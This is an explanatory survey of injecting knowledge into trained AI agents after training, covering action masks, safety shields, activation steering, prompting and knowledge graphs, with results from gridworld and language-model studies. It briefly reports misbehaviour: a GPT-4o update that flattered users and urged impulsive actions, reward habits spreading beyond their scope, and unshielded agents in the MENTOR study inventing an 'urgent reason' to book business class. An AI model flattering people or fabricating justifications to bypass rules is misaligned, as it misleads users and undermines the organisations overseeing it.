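# Changing an AI Agent's Behaviour by Injecting Knowledge After Training

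## How trained systems get their behaviour, and where knowledge can be added afterwards

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses a series of actions to carry out a task. The term covers a simulated figure on a grid, a robot, and a language model that edits files on a computer. Most agents are now neural networks, which get their behaviour from training, a procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Developers normally freeze those numbers when training ends, before deploying the system. If they later want different behaviour, they usually train it further. But people can also change a finished agent's behaviour without changing those numbers, by adding external rules, giving it something to read, or altering its internal calculations while it runs.

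### A household robot and a new rule

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that learns household chores while engineers move it from simulation to practice rooms to real homes, adjusting its rewards and sensors. Suppose such a robot has finished training and now vacuums a family's house. The family then has a baby and makes a rule that the robot's training didn't cover, which is that it must not vacuum the nursery between one and three in the afternoon.

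The robot's *policy* is the function that turns its observations (a camera image, the time, the charge in its battery) into an action. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write it as π(s, a) = Pr(a | s), the probability of picking action a in state s. The policy currently gives "enter the nursery" a high probability when the nursery floor is dirty, regardless of the time.

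It got that way through reinforcement learning. After every action in training, a *reward* function returned a number: one point for a patch of dirt removed, say, and minus twenty for a broken vase. The procedure searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The policy is a neural network, and its *weights* (w) are the numbers that training sets. Under one of the simplest learning rules, REINFORCE, the robot acts for a while, the training program adds up the discounted reward G that followed each action, and then it changes the weights:

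w ← w + γ^t G ∇_w ln π_w(a_t | s_t)

The gradient term gives the direction to move the weights to make the action at step t more probable in that situation. G sets how far to move them, and γ^t shrinks the move for later steps. The formula includes G but has no term for what the designers intended. The robot also uses the same weights in the nursery and the kitchen, so an update from one room can change what it does in the other.

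*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that already works. It can use rewards, or examples of the right behaviour for the network to imitate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes the language models behind ChatGPT. Developers take a pre-trained model and train it on ideal responses that people or existing models wrote. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the highly rated ones more likely. To teach the robot the nursery rule this way, its maker would collect recordings of robots turning away from nurseries after lunch, or add a penalty to the reward, then train again and ship new weights.

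*Activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it combines an input, such as a camera frame, with its weights, layer by layer. Each new frame produces new activations. If the robot plans its day with a language model, that model also has a *context*, which is all the text it receives before its next output, such as the maker's standing instructions, a log of the morning's work and whatever the family has typed. Adding a sentence to the context changes the activations and perhaps the action, but not the weights.

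### Why people look for an alternative to retraining

An agent can earn a high reward in ways that nobody wanted. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The clicks therefore probably contributed, but how much is unknown. The update had looked good in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users.

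By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing text at the start of the model's context. On Monday it began returning to the old weights, which took around 24 hours even though that model already existed. Learning a new behaviour from rewards takes far longer. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* that learning time grows with the size of the environment, until the search for an optimal policy becomes impractical.

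Training can also have side effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Some months later, staff noticed that "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward for that personality scored answers with creature words above answers without them. Developers had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in samples without those instructions. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which some of the rewarded answers later became examples for fine-tuning.

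This case is useful because goblins are easy to count, whereas a slight change in how cautious a model is has no keyword to search for. By the time OpenAI found the cause, its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, so the developers of Codex, its coding agent, added an instruction to the prompt that discouraged mentions of the creatures. OpenAI also published a short command that starts Codex without that instruction. The instruction suppressed the habit but left it in the weights. For a lasting fix, OpenAI changed the training by removing the reward and filtering the data.

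Fine-tuning on plain facts has a similar problem. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on documents it had not seen before. Full fine-tuning taught the model facts but made it worse at putting them in the required form, and it did worst on the tests that penalise malformed answers. The researchers connect this result with *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities as new training overwrites them.

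### Injection and its four entry points

*Injection* means supplying knowledge to a trained system without changing its training objective or its weights. The nursery rule can be injected in four places.

The maker can leave the policy unchanged and add a rule that filters its choices before the robot moves. A few lines of code check the clock and the map and, when the nursery is off limits, remove "enter the nursery" from the list of available actions (an action mask). The robot then takes the best remaining option. This works with any policy, as long as the code can recognise the situation. In this case, someone must already have marked the nursery on the map.

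The family can also type the rule into the robot's context. This works only if the policy accepts text and has already been trained to respond to instructions, so it rules out a robot whose only input is a camera. The advantage of text is that it can include a reason. If told "the baby is asleep", a capable model may work out that it should not run the blender next door either.

An engineer with access to the network's internals can also edit its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. If some pattern in these numbers corresponds to the room the robot is heading for, the engineer can overwrite that pattern or add a fixed vector to it, called a steering vector. The knowledge doesn't have to be put into a sentence, but someone has to find the pattern first.

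The last place to add knowledge is in what the agent values. This would mean finding a concept the network has already learned, such as a child sleeping undisturbed, and making it one of the goals the robot plans for. So far this is only a proposal. It is difficult in large part because a policy trained with a rule like REINFORCE is a single function from observations to actions, with no labelled part that holds its goals.

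Surveys of reinforcement learning use different categories, mostly because they deal with agents that are still learning. Najar and Chetouani list the reward function, the value function (an estimate of future reward), the policy and the final decision as the four stages where human advice can enter. Abel and colleagues treat the agent as a black box, so a person can alter only the states it observes, the rewards it receives and the actions it sends out. Bignold and colleagues distinguish changes to the reward, to internal processing and to action selection, and allow for outside information before, during or after training.

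Freeze the weights and some of these doors close. A reward sent to a network that no longer updates has no effect whatever. What still works is anything that changes the observation, the computation in progress or the decision. One method in Najar and Chetouani's survey, Action Biasing, is a good example of the last. It keeps a separate model Ĥ that predicts how much a human teacher would approve of each action, and adds this to the agent's own action values Q only at the moment of choice:

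a* = argmax_a [Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)]

Here β sets the weight of the teacher's opinion. The stored values Q do not change, so removing Ĥ restores the agent's original behaviour.

### Borderline cases

Reward shaping, which adds extra terms to the reward during training, falls outside the definition because it changes the objective. Other cases are harder to classify, and the literature uses "knowledge injection" too broadly to help much. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes four families of methods under that name. In the formulas below, M is the model, θ its weights, x the input and y the output. Retrieval fetches relevant passages R(x, K) from a knowledge base K and passes them to the model along with the question: y = M(x, R(x, K); θ). Prompting puts an instruction p in front of the input: y = M([p, x]; θ). Both leave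 θ unchanged and count as injection in the narrow sense. The other two families count as training, since one trains the knowledge into θ and the other trains adapters, which are small modules that sit beside frozen weights.

Song and colleagues add that prompting makes limited use of new knowledge and mainly activates what a model already has. That follows from their decision to classify all outside information as retrieval. But the nursery rule is new information by any ordinary standard, and it is given to the model in a prompt.

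Weight editing makes a small, calculated change to selected weights to alter one fact or habit. It needs no new reward and perhaps no training run, but it does change the model's weights. Soft prompts are sequences of vectors placed before the input, as words would be. They require a training run, in which gradient descent tunes the vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, class soft prompts as a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Rakotonirina and colleagues class a closely related method, the Cartridge, among those that work on representations. A Cartridge is a trained block of the model's cached internal numbers that stands in for a document.

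Their results also suggest that freezing a model's weights does not necessarily protect its other abilities. Models with Cartridges lost 6% on control tests of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general knowledge, and 13% on coding alone, although none of the original weights had changed. LoRA, which trains a compact update to the weights, did not cause such forgetting. Whether an intervention leaves other behaviour intact therefore needs to be measured case by case.

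### Advice programs in the 1990s

People wanted to tell machines things long before there were language models. Najar and Chetouani trace the idea to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959, a program meant to learn from what people told it. Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, built a version for reinforcement learning. Their agent played a video game with enemies, obstacles and rewards to collect. It used Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after action a in state s, and each step of play corrects the estimate:

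Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward r just received with the value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the better-informed one.

A person watched the agent play and could write advice at any time in a simple programming language. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides about the work (Nandivada, 2000), reproduces a sample: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east, then north. The system converted each program into additional hidden units in the Q-network, which connected the sensor readings in the rule to the recommended moves. Ordinary training then resumed and adjusted the new units along with the old ones.

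Agents without advice reached an average total reinforcement of 1.32 after 3,000 episodes. Others trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four pieces of advice, trained for another 2,000 and ended between 1.72 and 2.01. Nandivada's slides also break the results down by type of advice. Agents with advice on eliminating enemies captured 0.44 of them on average, against 0.15 without advice. Agents with advice on what to do when surrounded survived longest, at 46.2 actions against 32.7 without advice. Each of these two pieces of advice brought the largest gain on the measure it addressed, though all four helped somewhat on every measure. Giving the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000 made no difference to the final level. The journal version, Maclin and Shavlik's *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), found that further advice brought further gains, but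 limited its main result to good advice.

This was not injection by the definition above, because although the objective stayed the same, the network gained new units and its weights kept changing. That continued training could undo the effects of poor advice, and nothing in a frozen system does this. If the family types the wrong hours into the robot's context, the robot will keep to them until somebody notices.

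### Criteria for comparing the methods

In April 2026, Ostermann and colleagues published the most systematic comparison so far of prompting, fine-tuning and steering (their word for editing activations at run time). They picture the weights as a landscape of possible behaviour. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path across it. They rate each method on seven properties, with efficiency split into compute and data. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the property, a minus means they regularly report it as a limitation or drawback, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, thin or heavily dependent on the task.

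| Criterion | Meaning | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompts, LoRA | Steering: difference | Steering: optimised | Steering: dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | stable behaviour over repeated trials and varied inputs within the domain | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalization | carries over to settings absent from training | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | little spillover into other behaviour | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
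| Compute efficiency | low cost to set up and run | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | works with few or noisy examples | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | combines with other adaptations | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | easy to apply and evaluate | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | easy to undo | + | − | + | + | + | + |

The fine-tuning column includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. The three kinds of steering differ in where the edit comes from. Difference-based steering computes the edit by subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set. Optimised steering learns it by gradient descent. Dictionary-based steering picks it from a large catalogue of features that a separate network has extracted.

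In the table, fine-tuning scores well on reliability and poorly on everything else. Prompting is easy and takes few resources, but it is unreliable, because small changes to the wording or the order of examples can change the result. Steering appears to be both reliable and precise, but its scores need qualifying. Difference-based steering gets a plus for reliability based on tests with inputs similar to those that produced the vector. It does less well on unfamiliar prompts, which is why it gets a zero for generalization in the next row. It gets a plus for specificity despite a loss of 2 to 4% on a broad test of knowledge. The zeros for usability are mostly there because hardly anyone has studied it.

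The ratings also come from separate studies with different models and tasks, so a plus beside a zero does not mean that one method did better than the other in a direct comparison. Ostermann and colleagues call the table "indicative rather than definitive", which seems right. At one point they say that steering needs no gradient computation, but their own appendix contradicts this for optimised steering. Optimised steering and soft prompts are similar in that both train a few vectors while the weights stay frozen. They are classified in different families because the vectors go into different parts of the network.

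None of the eight rows measures how long a change lasts in use. An injection is fully reliable only if it has the intended effect across inputs, lasts as long as people need it and leaves other behaviour intact. Reliability, generalization and specificity cover much of this, but a prompt could score well on all three and still stop working once a week of cleaning logs has filled the robot's context.

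Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when the new behaviour should be global and permanent, prompting for quick and exploratory changes, and steering for conditional or temporary ones. The nursery rule applies to one room for two hours a day, and the family will drop it within a few years, so retraining looks like a poor fit. The table has no column for a rule outside the policy, though an engineer would probably try that first.

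## A gridworld agent given rules in a knowledge graph

Rules outside the policy are easiest to study in an environment much smaller than a house. MiniGrid is a collection of simulated rooms divided into square cells. In its DoorKey task, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, receiving a reward only when it gets there. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) gave agents the same facts about this task in three ways, then removed or corrupted some of the facts and measured the effect on performance.

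The facts are stored in a knowledge graph, a list of triples that each link two things by a relation. Three triples matter for the task: (agent, can_pick, key), (key, opens, door) and (door, blocks, goal). The rest are about other objects, colours and states in MiniGrid.

None of the three methods counts as injection in this study, because the agents were still learning. Reward shaping never counts, because it alters the reward, but it is a useful comparison because a wrong fact has a very different effect in a shaping reward than in an action mask.

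### How the graph reaches the agent

The mildest method adds a few numbers to the agent's observation that indicate, for example, whether it is carrying the key or whether an open door is in view. Each number appears only if the graph contains the matching fact. The agent could already work this out from what it sees, so the numbers are mostly a convenience.

The action mask covers two actions, "pick up" and "toggle" (which opens doors). Movement is always available. When the agent faces an object x, the mask removes action a if

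K_a ∧ ¬app_a(x)

K_a is true if the graph contains any facts about which objects the action works on, and app_a(x) is true if it contains the fact that the action works on x. For example, if the graph lists things the agent can pick up, and the object in front of the agent isn't on the list, the mask removes "pick up". If the graph has no such list, the mask does not remove the action.

Suppose the agent is facing the key, and its policy gives "pick up" a probability of 0.5, "toggle" 0.3 and "turn left" 0.2. Keys can't be toggled, so the mask sets the 0.3 to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.7. "Pick up" rises to 0.71 and "turn left" to 0.29. If the fact (agent, can_pick, key) is replaced with (agent, can_pick, green), the kind of error Syed introduced, the graph still lists things the agent can pick up, but the key is no longer among them. The mask therefore removes "pick up"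 too. This leaves only "turn left", with a probability of 1, so the agent always turns away from the key, even though its policy still gives "pick up" the highest probability.

Reward shaping leaves every action available and pays the agent for progress. Syed defines a potential Φ, a score for how far along the agent is: 1 point for carrying the key, 2 for having an open door in view and 1 for having the goal in view, all multiplied by 0.5. Again, each item counts only if the graph contains the fact behind it. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

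F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 here. Picking up the key earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495. Dropping it costs 0.5, so the agent can't get rich by picking it up and dropping it over and over, as it could with a plain bonus for each pick-up.

The formula also has a more general property. Add up the discounted extra rewards over a whole episode:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀)

The positive term from each step cancels the negative term from the next one, and Syed sets the potential to zero when the episode ends. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Shaping therefore changes the total for every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. It holds even if the potential comes from a graph full of nonsense, though such a graph can slow learning.

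Masks have no such protection. If every optimal policy picks up the key and the mask forbids that action, the agent can no longer follow any of those policies, and the best remaining policy is worse. In DoorKey, that policy earns no reward, because an agent without the key never reaches the goal.

Syed notes that the theorem assumes a potential that depends on the true state of the world, whereas the potential in the study depends on the agent's partial view. Syed therefore treats the robustness of shaping here as something to test.

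### Missing and corrupted facts

Most agents trained for 120,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for neural network policies. Syed repeated each condition with different random seeds and summarised each run by the area under its learning curve, which is high when an agent starts earning the true reward early. On MiniGrid's easiest tasks, the area was about 0.9.

Over thirty seeds on the small DoorKey map, agents without a graph averaged 0.39. The average was 0.43 with the extra observations, 0.65 with shaping and 0.69 with masking. Agents solved the task in 29 of 30 runs with shaping, 26 with masking and 21 without a graph.

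To test whether any extra signal would have helped, regardless of its content, Syed shuffled the graph, keeping the relations and the number of facts but re-pairing the things they connected. The area fell to 0.34 for masking and 0.45 for shaping, so most of the benefit had come from the task information in the facts.

Syed then varied how many of the three critical facts the graph contained and whether they were correct. The table combines three sets of runs. The areas are averages over fifteen seeds, and the average without a graph was 0.39. The solve rates come from ten seeds. The "needed actions" are 2,595 moments at which an agent moving at random faced the key, or faced the door while carrying the key.

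| Critical facts in the graph | Shaping: area | Hard mask: area | Needed actions the mask blocked | Hard mask: solve rate | Soft mask: solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.36 | 0.00 | 81.6% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| one | 0.53 | 0.27 | 53.3% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| two | 0.52 | 0.34 | 28.6% | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| three, correct | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| three, corrupted | 0.42 | 0.00 | 81.6% | 0.00 | 0.10 |

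Shaping with corrupted facts did about as well as using no graph. The mask did better than shaping when all three facts were present and correct, but worse than no graph when any was missing or wrong. The harm came from removing needed actions rather than from removing too many. With corrupted facts the mask removed only 13.4% of all actions, but these included most of the needed ones, whereas with the complete graph it removed 26.2% and never a needed one.

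A graph with none of the three facts blocked as many needed actions as the corrupted graph. This is likely because it still listed other things to pick up or open, and the mask treats anything missing from a list as forbidden. With no list at all, the mask would not block these actions, because the rule only removes an action if the graph contains something about it.

The soft mask in the last column subtracts a penalty from the policy's raw score for an action instead of removing the action. With a penalty of 2, each suspect action keeps e⁻² (about 14%) of its weight before the probabilities are rescaled. In the example with the wrong rule, "pick up" would have a probability of 0.22 instead of zero, and the agent would probably take the key after a few tries. The soft mask made the agents more reliable when facts were missing, but they performed somewhat worse when the graph was perfect.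 At the penalty Syed used, it barely helped with corrupted facts.

The graph made little difference on the two of the six MiniGrid tasks without keys or doors. It helped most on tasks where agents learned almost nothing without it. On a larger DoorKey map, for example, the area was 0.01 without a graph, 0.18 with shaping and 0.37 with the mask.

The theorem about shaping does not cover how long an agent takes to find the best policy, and one kind of learner did worse with shaping. Syed repeated the experiment with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate entry for every observation instead of using a neural network. Masking raised its area from 0.26 to 0.38, but shaping lowered it to 0.13. Syed suspected that the shaping reward was too large relative to the task reward and tried smaller and larger versions. The smallest brought the area back to the level of the control, but the solve rate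 did not exceed 0.02 at any size, compared with 0.53 without shaping. Whether shaping is "harmless if wrong" therefore depends on the learner, since it harmed this one even with correct facts.

Syed also looked for an effect outside gridworlds, in records of 16,912 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis. A policy trained on past treatment decisions received medical facts from the graph through extra observations or shaping. On a scale where survival counts as +15 and death as −15, the estimated value was 8.83 without the graph, 8.79 with extra observations and 8.87 with shaping, each with a margin of nearly 0.3. An earlier run with a single seed had seemed to show differences, but they did not replicate. Two of the five clinical concepts that the method relied on had no relations in the graph, which may explain the lack of a clear difference. Syed did not test a mask, the method that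 did best in the gridworlds, because building a clinically valid one would be a large project.

### Rules around a policy that no longer learns

The benefits in Syed's study are mostly faster learning, which doesn't help a frozen agent because it no longer learns. The damage does still apply, because the mask would block the same actions for a frozen policy. Syed counted those blocked actions with an agent that moved at random and learned nothing, so the count doesn't depend on learning.

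Removing a mask can also hurt performance if the policy trained with it. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), agents that had always had a correct mask in training fell to a return of −0.9 without it, because they had never needed to learn which actions were valid. Agents that had also learned to predict the valid actions scored 43.2 using their own predictions. This favours adding rules after training, since a policy that learned without a rule doesn't depend on it and the rule is easier to remove.

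Engineers who want guarantees use a more elaborate filter called a shield. Later work builds on the version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). This method needs a simplified model of how the environment can behave and a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". An algorithm treats the model and the rule as a game in which the environment may make any move the model permits, and finds the set W of situations from which the agent can stay safe for ever. The shield then permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a situation in W.

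One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and after each switch the valve must stay as it is for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which is too much if the tank already holds 94, so the limit follows without anyone writing it into the rule. Syed's mask can't derive such a limit because it checks only the object in front of the agent.

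*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this kind of look-ahead to MiniGrid, in a room where the agent can slip into lava. The software computes the risk of every action in every state and gives the agent the result as a yes-or-no mask, which keeps the agent a certain distance from the lava. An agent without the shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training.

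Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields never let the agent break the rule, and that they block an action only if the model leaves open some way for it to end in a violation. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the algorithm counts that as a win for the agent, and neither guarantee holds from then on. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing shields usually assume the relevant dynamics are known, which is seldom true in practice. Its method uses samples to estimate a range for each probability and guards against the worst case in that range. The guarantee then holds with high confidence instead of certainty, and the agent's reward improves as samples accumulate.

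Alshiekh and colleagues mostly used shields during training, but they note that a shield can also work on a fixed policy if it checks actions after the policy has chosen them. The policy needs no information about the shield, so a shield used this way fully counts as injecting knowledge after training.

A shield of this type can only prevent actions. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to things an agent must eventually do, such as visit a charging station. Its shield, STARs, works with a finished policy without modifying it. It counts how often the agent has passed up the required action, multiplies the count by an adjustable enforcement setting and adds the result to the action's probability. Suppose the three actions have the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last one is required. With a setting of 0.1, three missed chances raise its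 probability from 0.2 to 0.5, which becomes 0.38 when all three are rescaled to sum to 1.

In tests on 383 random grids, a higher setting made a trained robot visit the required area more often and earn less of its original reward, particularly when the area and the reward were far apart. Users could also add walls and new targets while the robot was running. The researchers then used the shield to direct a simulated lunar lander to the landing pad, after its policy had learned to touch down safely anywhere. They provide recordings of the lander but no success rates.

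### Editing the rules and keeping the policy

Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, want people to handle changed requirements this way as a matter of course. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments. They propose a knowledge graph G that contains hard constraints, softer preferences and rules about when actions apply. At each step the agent looks up the set A_G(s) of actions that the constraints permit in state s and chooses among them:

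π̃(a | s, G) ∝ π(a | s, G) · 1[a ∈ A_G(s)]

The last factor is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for any other. This is the same calculation as in the key example, and Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that the enforcement is not new. They propose that people change the agent's behaviour by editing the graph. If a company decides that a tool now requires a supervisor's approval, someone adds a constraint, and the permitted set changes at the next step. There is a record of which edit caused which change in behaviour, whereas the cause is much harder to trace after fine-tuning.

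The proposal is less convincing on preferences, such as avoiding noisy actions at night. Its main formula subtracts a penalty from the reward, but changing the reward doesn't affect a frozen policy. The paper's alternative, reweighting the permitted actions, would work without training. Khandelwal and colleagues also cite the shaping theorem in support, but it covers only rewards of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A penalty for noisy actions doesn't have that form and is meant to change which policy is best.

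They concede that a policy may act poorly after an edit that removes many of its options, and suggest limited fine-tuning to repair it. The vacuuming robot, for example, had no reason in training to learn what to do in front of a dirty nursery it couldn't enter. Once a mask removes "enter the nursery", its next choice might be "wait at the door", and the robot could obey the rule by standing there until three o'clock without cleaning anything.

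Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in a gridworld. They trained an agent to reach a goal, then put obstacles across its usual path. Without a shield, the agent followed the old path and crashed. With a simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it halted beside the obstacle and never moved again, because the policy kept selecting the same move and the shield kept replacing it.

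Their solution is to plan ahead with the shield included. When the policy is heading for something unsafe, the program makes a temporary copy of the agent's action values, simulates the next few steps with the shield switched on, updates the copy and chooses an action from it. The values learned in training don't change. With a planning horizon of zero, the agent was still looping after 30 steps, but with a horizon of one it found a way round that was on average 6% longer than the shortest route. After retraining, the agent found the shortest route. Planning avoids retraining, but it takes more computation at each step and needs a model of the environment to simulate.

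In another test, Jin and colleagues closed a gate that had been open during training and reopened it at the third step. The simple shield did best because the agent happened to be waiting at the gate when it opened. If the gate had opened later, the agent would have kept waiting there until it did.

Planning can't help an agent if the shield blocks every good option. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares shields of different strictness for groups of agents. Under the strictest shield, trained policies did only slightly better than random ones. A less strict shield also prevented all collisions, and the agents still reached most of their targets.

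### Matching symbols to observations

Every rule so far contains words like "key", "door" or "nursery", and something has to connect them to what the agent observes. This is trivial in MiniGrid because the simulator labels each object, but a robot with a camera has only pixels. Khandelwal and colleagues call failure at this step a central risk, since a correct edit may then change nothing or change the wrong thing. If the family moves the cot into the study and nobody updates the map, the robot will keep avoiding the nursery and will vacuum next to the baby in the study.

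Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, design a shield for agents whose recognition system makes mistakes. Their test case is a simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft and must follow the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates from the camera image which of 15 states the robot is in (five positions across the taxiway times three headings). The researchers then apply conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces the network's single best guess with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the robot may be too far left or too far right, and steering either way is safe in only one of those cases, it must go straight.

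Sometimes no action is safe in all of them, and the robot gets stuck. At 95% this was uncommon, and the robot failed less often and completed more runs than with an ordinary shield, which treats the network's best guess as the truth. At 99% and above, the sets grew so large that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the robot meets the same mix of situations as in the calibration data. This may not hold, because a shield changes where the robot goes. Scarbro and colleagues leave a full guarantee to future work.

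For software agents, the equivalent of the camera image is a log of actions and results. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checked formal rules against recorded attacks on language-model agents. It found mainly that the usefulness of such checks depends as much on what the log records as on what the rule language can express. For example, a rule about who approved a payment can't be checked if the log doesn't include approvals.

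### Shields for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, short commands that do things like search a database or book a flight, and a program can check each call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for writing limits on such calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) enforces rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing the call, and reports 100% conformance and no harmful actions on its benchmarks. A shield should achieve roughly this by construction, but the result doesn't show whether the formal rules match what the organisation meant by them.

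*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from an organisation's existing manual. In its running example, a travel agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book flights under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. Language models working on their own often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

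First, three copies of a language model turn the manual into formal rules. One translates it, another writes test cases, and the third resolves disagreements. A program then builds a game like that of Alshiekh and colleagues and marks which tool calls are unsafe at each point and which make progress. While the agent works, another model, the labeler, converts the request and the tools' replies into the symbols the rules use. If the customer's request gives no urgent reason, the labeler records that, and the shield blocks business class regardless of what the agent generates later.

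When the shield blocks a call, it returns the relevant rule and suggests a permitted next step. Anand and colleagues compared it with three other guards that mostly just block calls. Under those guards, the agents often kept repeating the same forbidden call, much like the gridworld agent beside its obstacle.

The table gives the share of tasks that two commercial models completed correctly in all five of five attempts.

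| Test domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini, shielded | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so the change for Haiku 4.5 in retail could be chance, but every comparison goes in the same direction. The results are still well below 100%. A shield can enforce only the rules that the translation produced, and Anand and colleagues do not claim that the translation is always correct, particularly where the manual is ambiguous. Compliance fell when they used weaker models to translate. The labeler is also a weak point, since small open models did the job badly until the researchers fine-tuned one for it. The shield checks only tool calls, so it can't stop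 an agent from telling a customer something false.

The suggestions reach the agent as text, and Llama 3.1, an older open model, sometimes failed to act on them. The researchers therefore built a second version, based on STARs, for models whose output probabilities are accessible. It sets the probability of words that lead only to forbidden calls to zero and raises the probability of useful ones. On the four domains in the table, this raised Llama 3.1's score from between 5 and 20% to between 30 and 60%. On another benchmark, with tasks from banking and healthcare, it completed no tasks without a shield, 76% and 85% with the text version, and 43% and 59% with the version that changes the probabilities.

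## The same facts placed in the context and trained into the weights

When a shield blocks a language-model agent's tool call, it can add the rule that the call broke to the agent's context as a sentence. An organisation could instead fine-tune the agent beforehand on the organisation's whole manual, which would put the rule in the weights. The model receives the same fact either way, but the method affects what it can do with that fact afterwards.

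*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) compared further training with retrieving passages into the context as ways to teach a trained model the contents of a body of text. *FineTuneBench* (2024) noted that models do not reliably follow retrieved passages, especially those that conflict with their original training. Comparisons that use real facts are hard to interpret because the model may have already seen those facts in training.

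### Facts about femp and glon

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, avoided this by making up the facts. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on these facts or put them in its context, then asked about things that followed from the facts but weren't stated directly. They marked the model correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

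One set contains a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model must say whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Another contains 69 pairs of premises. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should pick the conclusion that all troff are yomp out of six statements. The largest set is a small encyclopedia of 2,200 articles on 110 categories of animals and objects. It keeps the structure of the real world but replaces real words with nonsense ones, so dogs are "gruds", mammals are "abmes" and warm-blooded is "rony". A model that learns that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should work out that gruds are rony.

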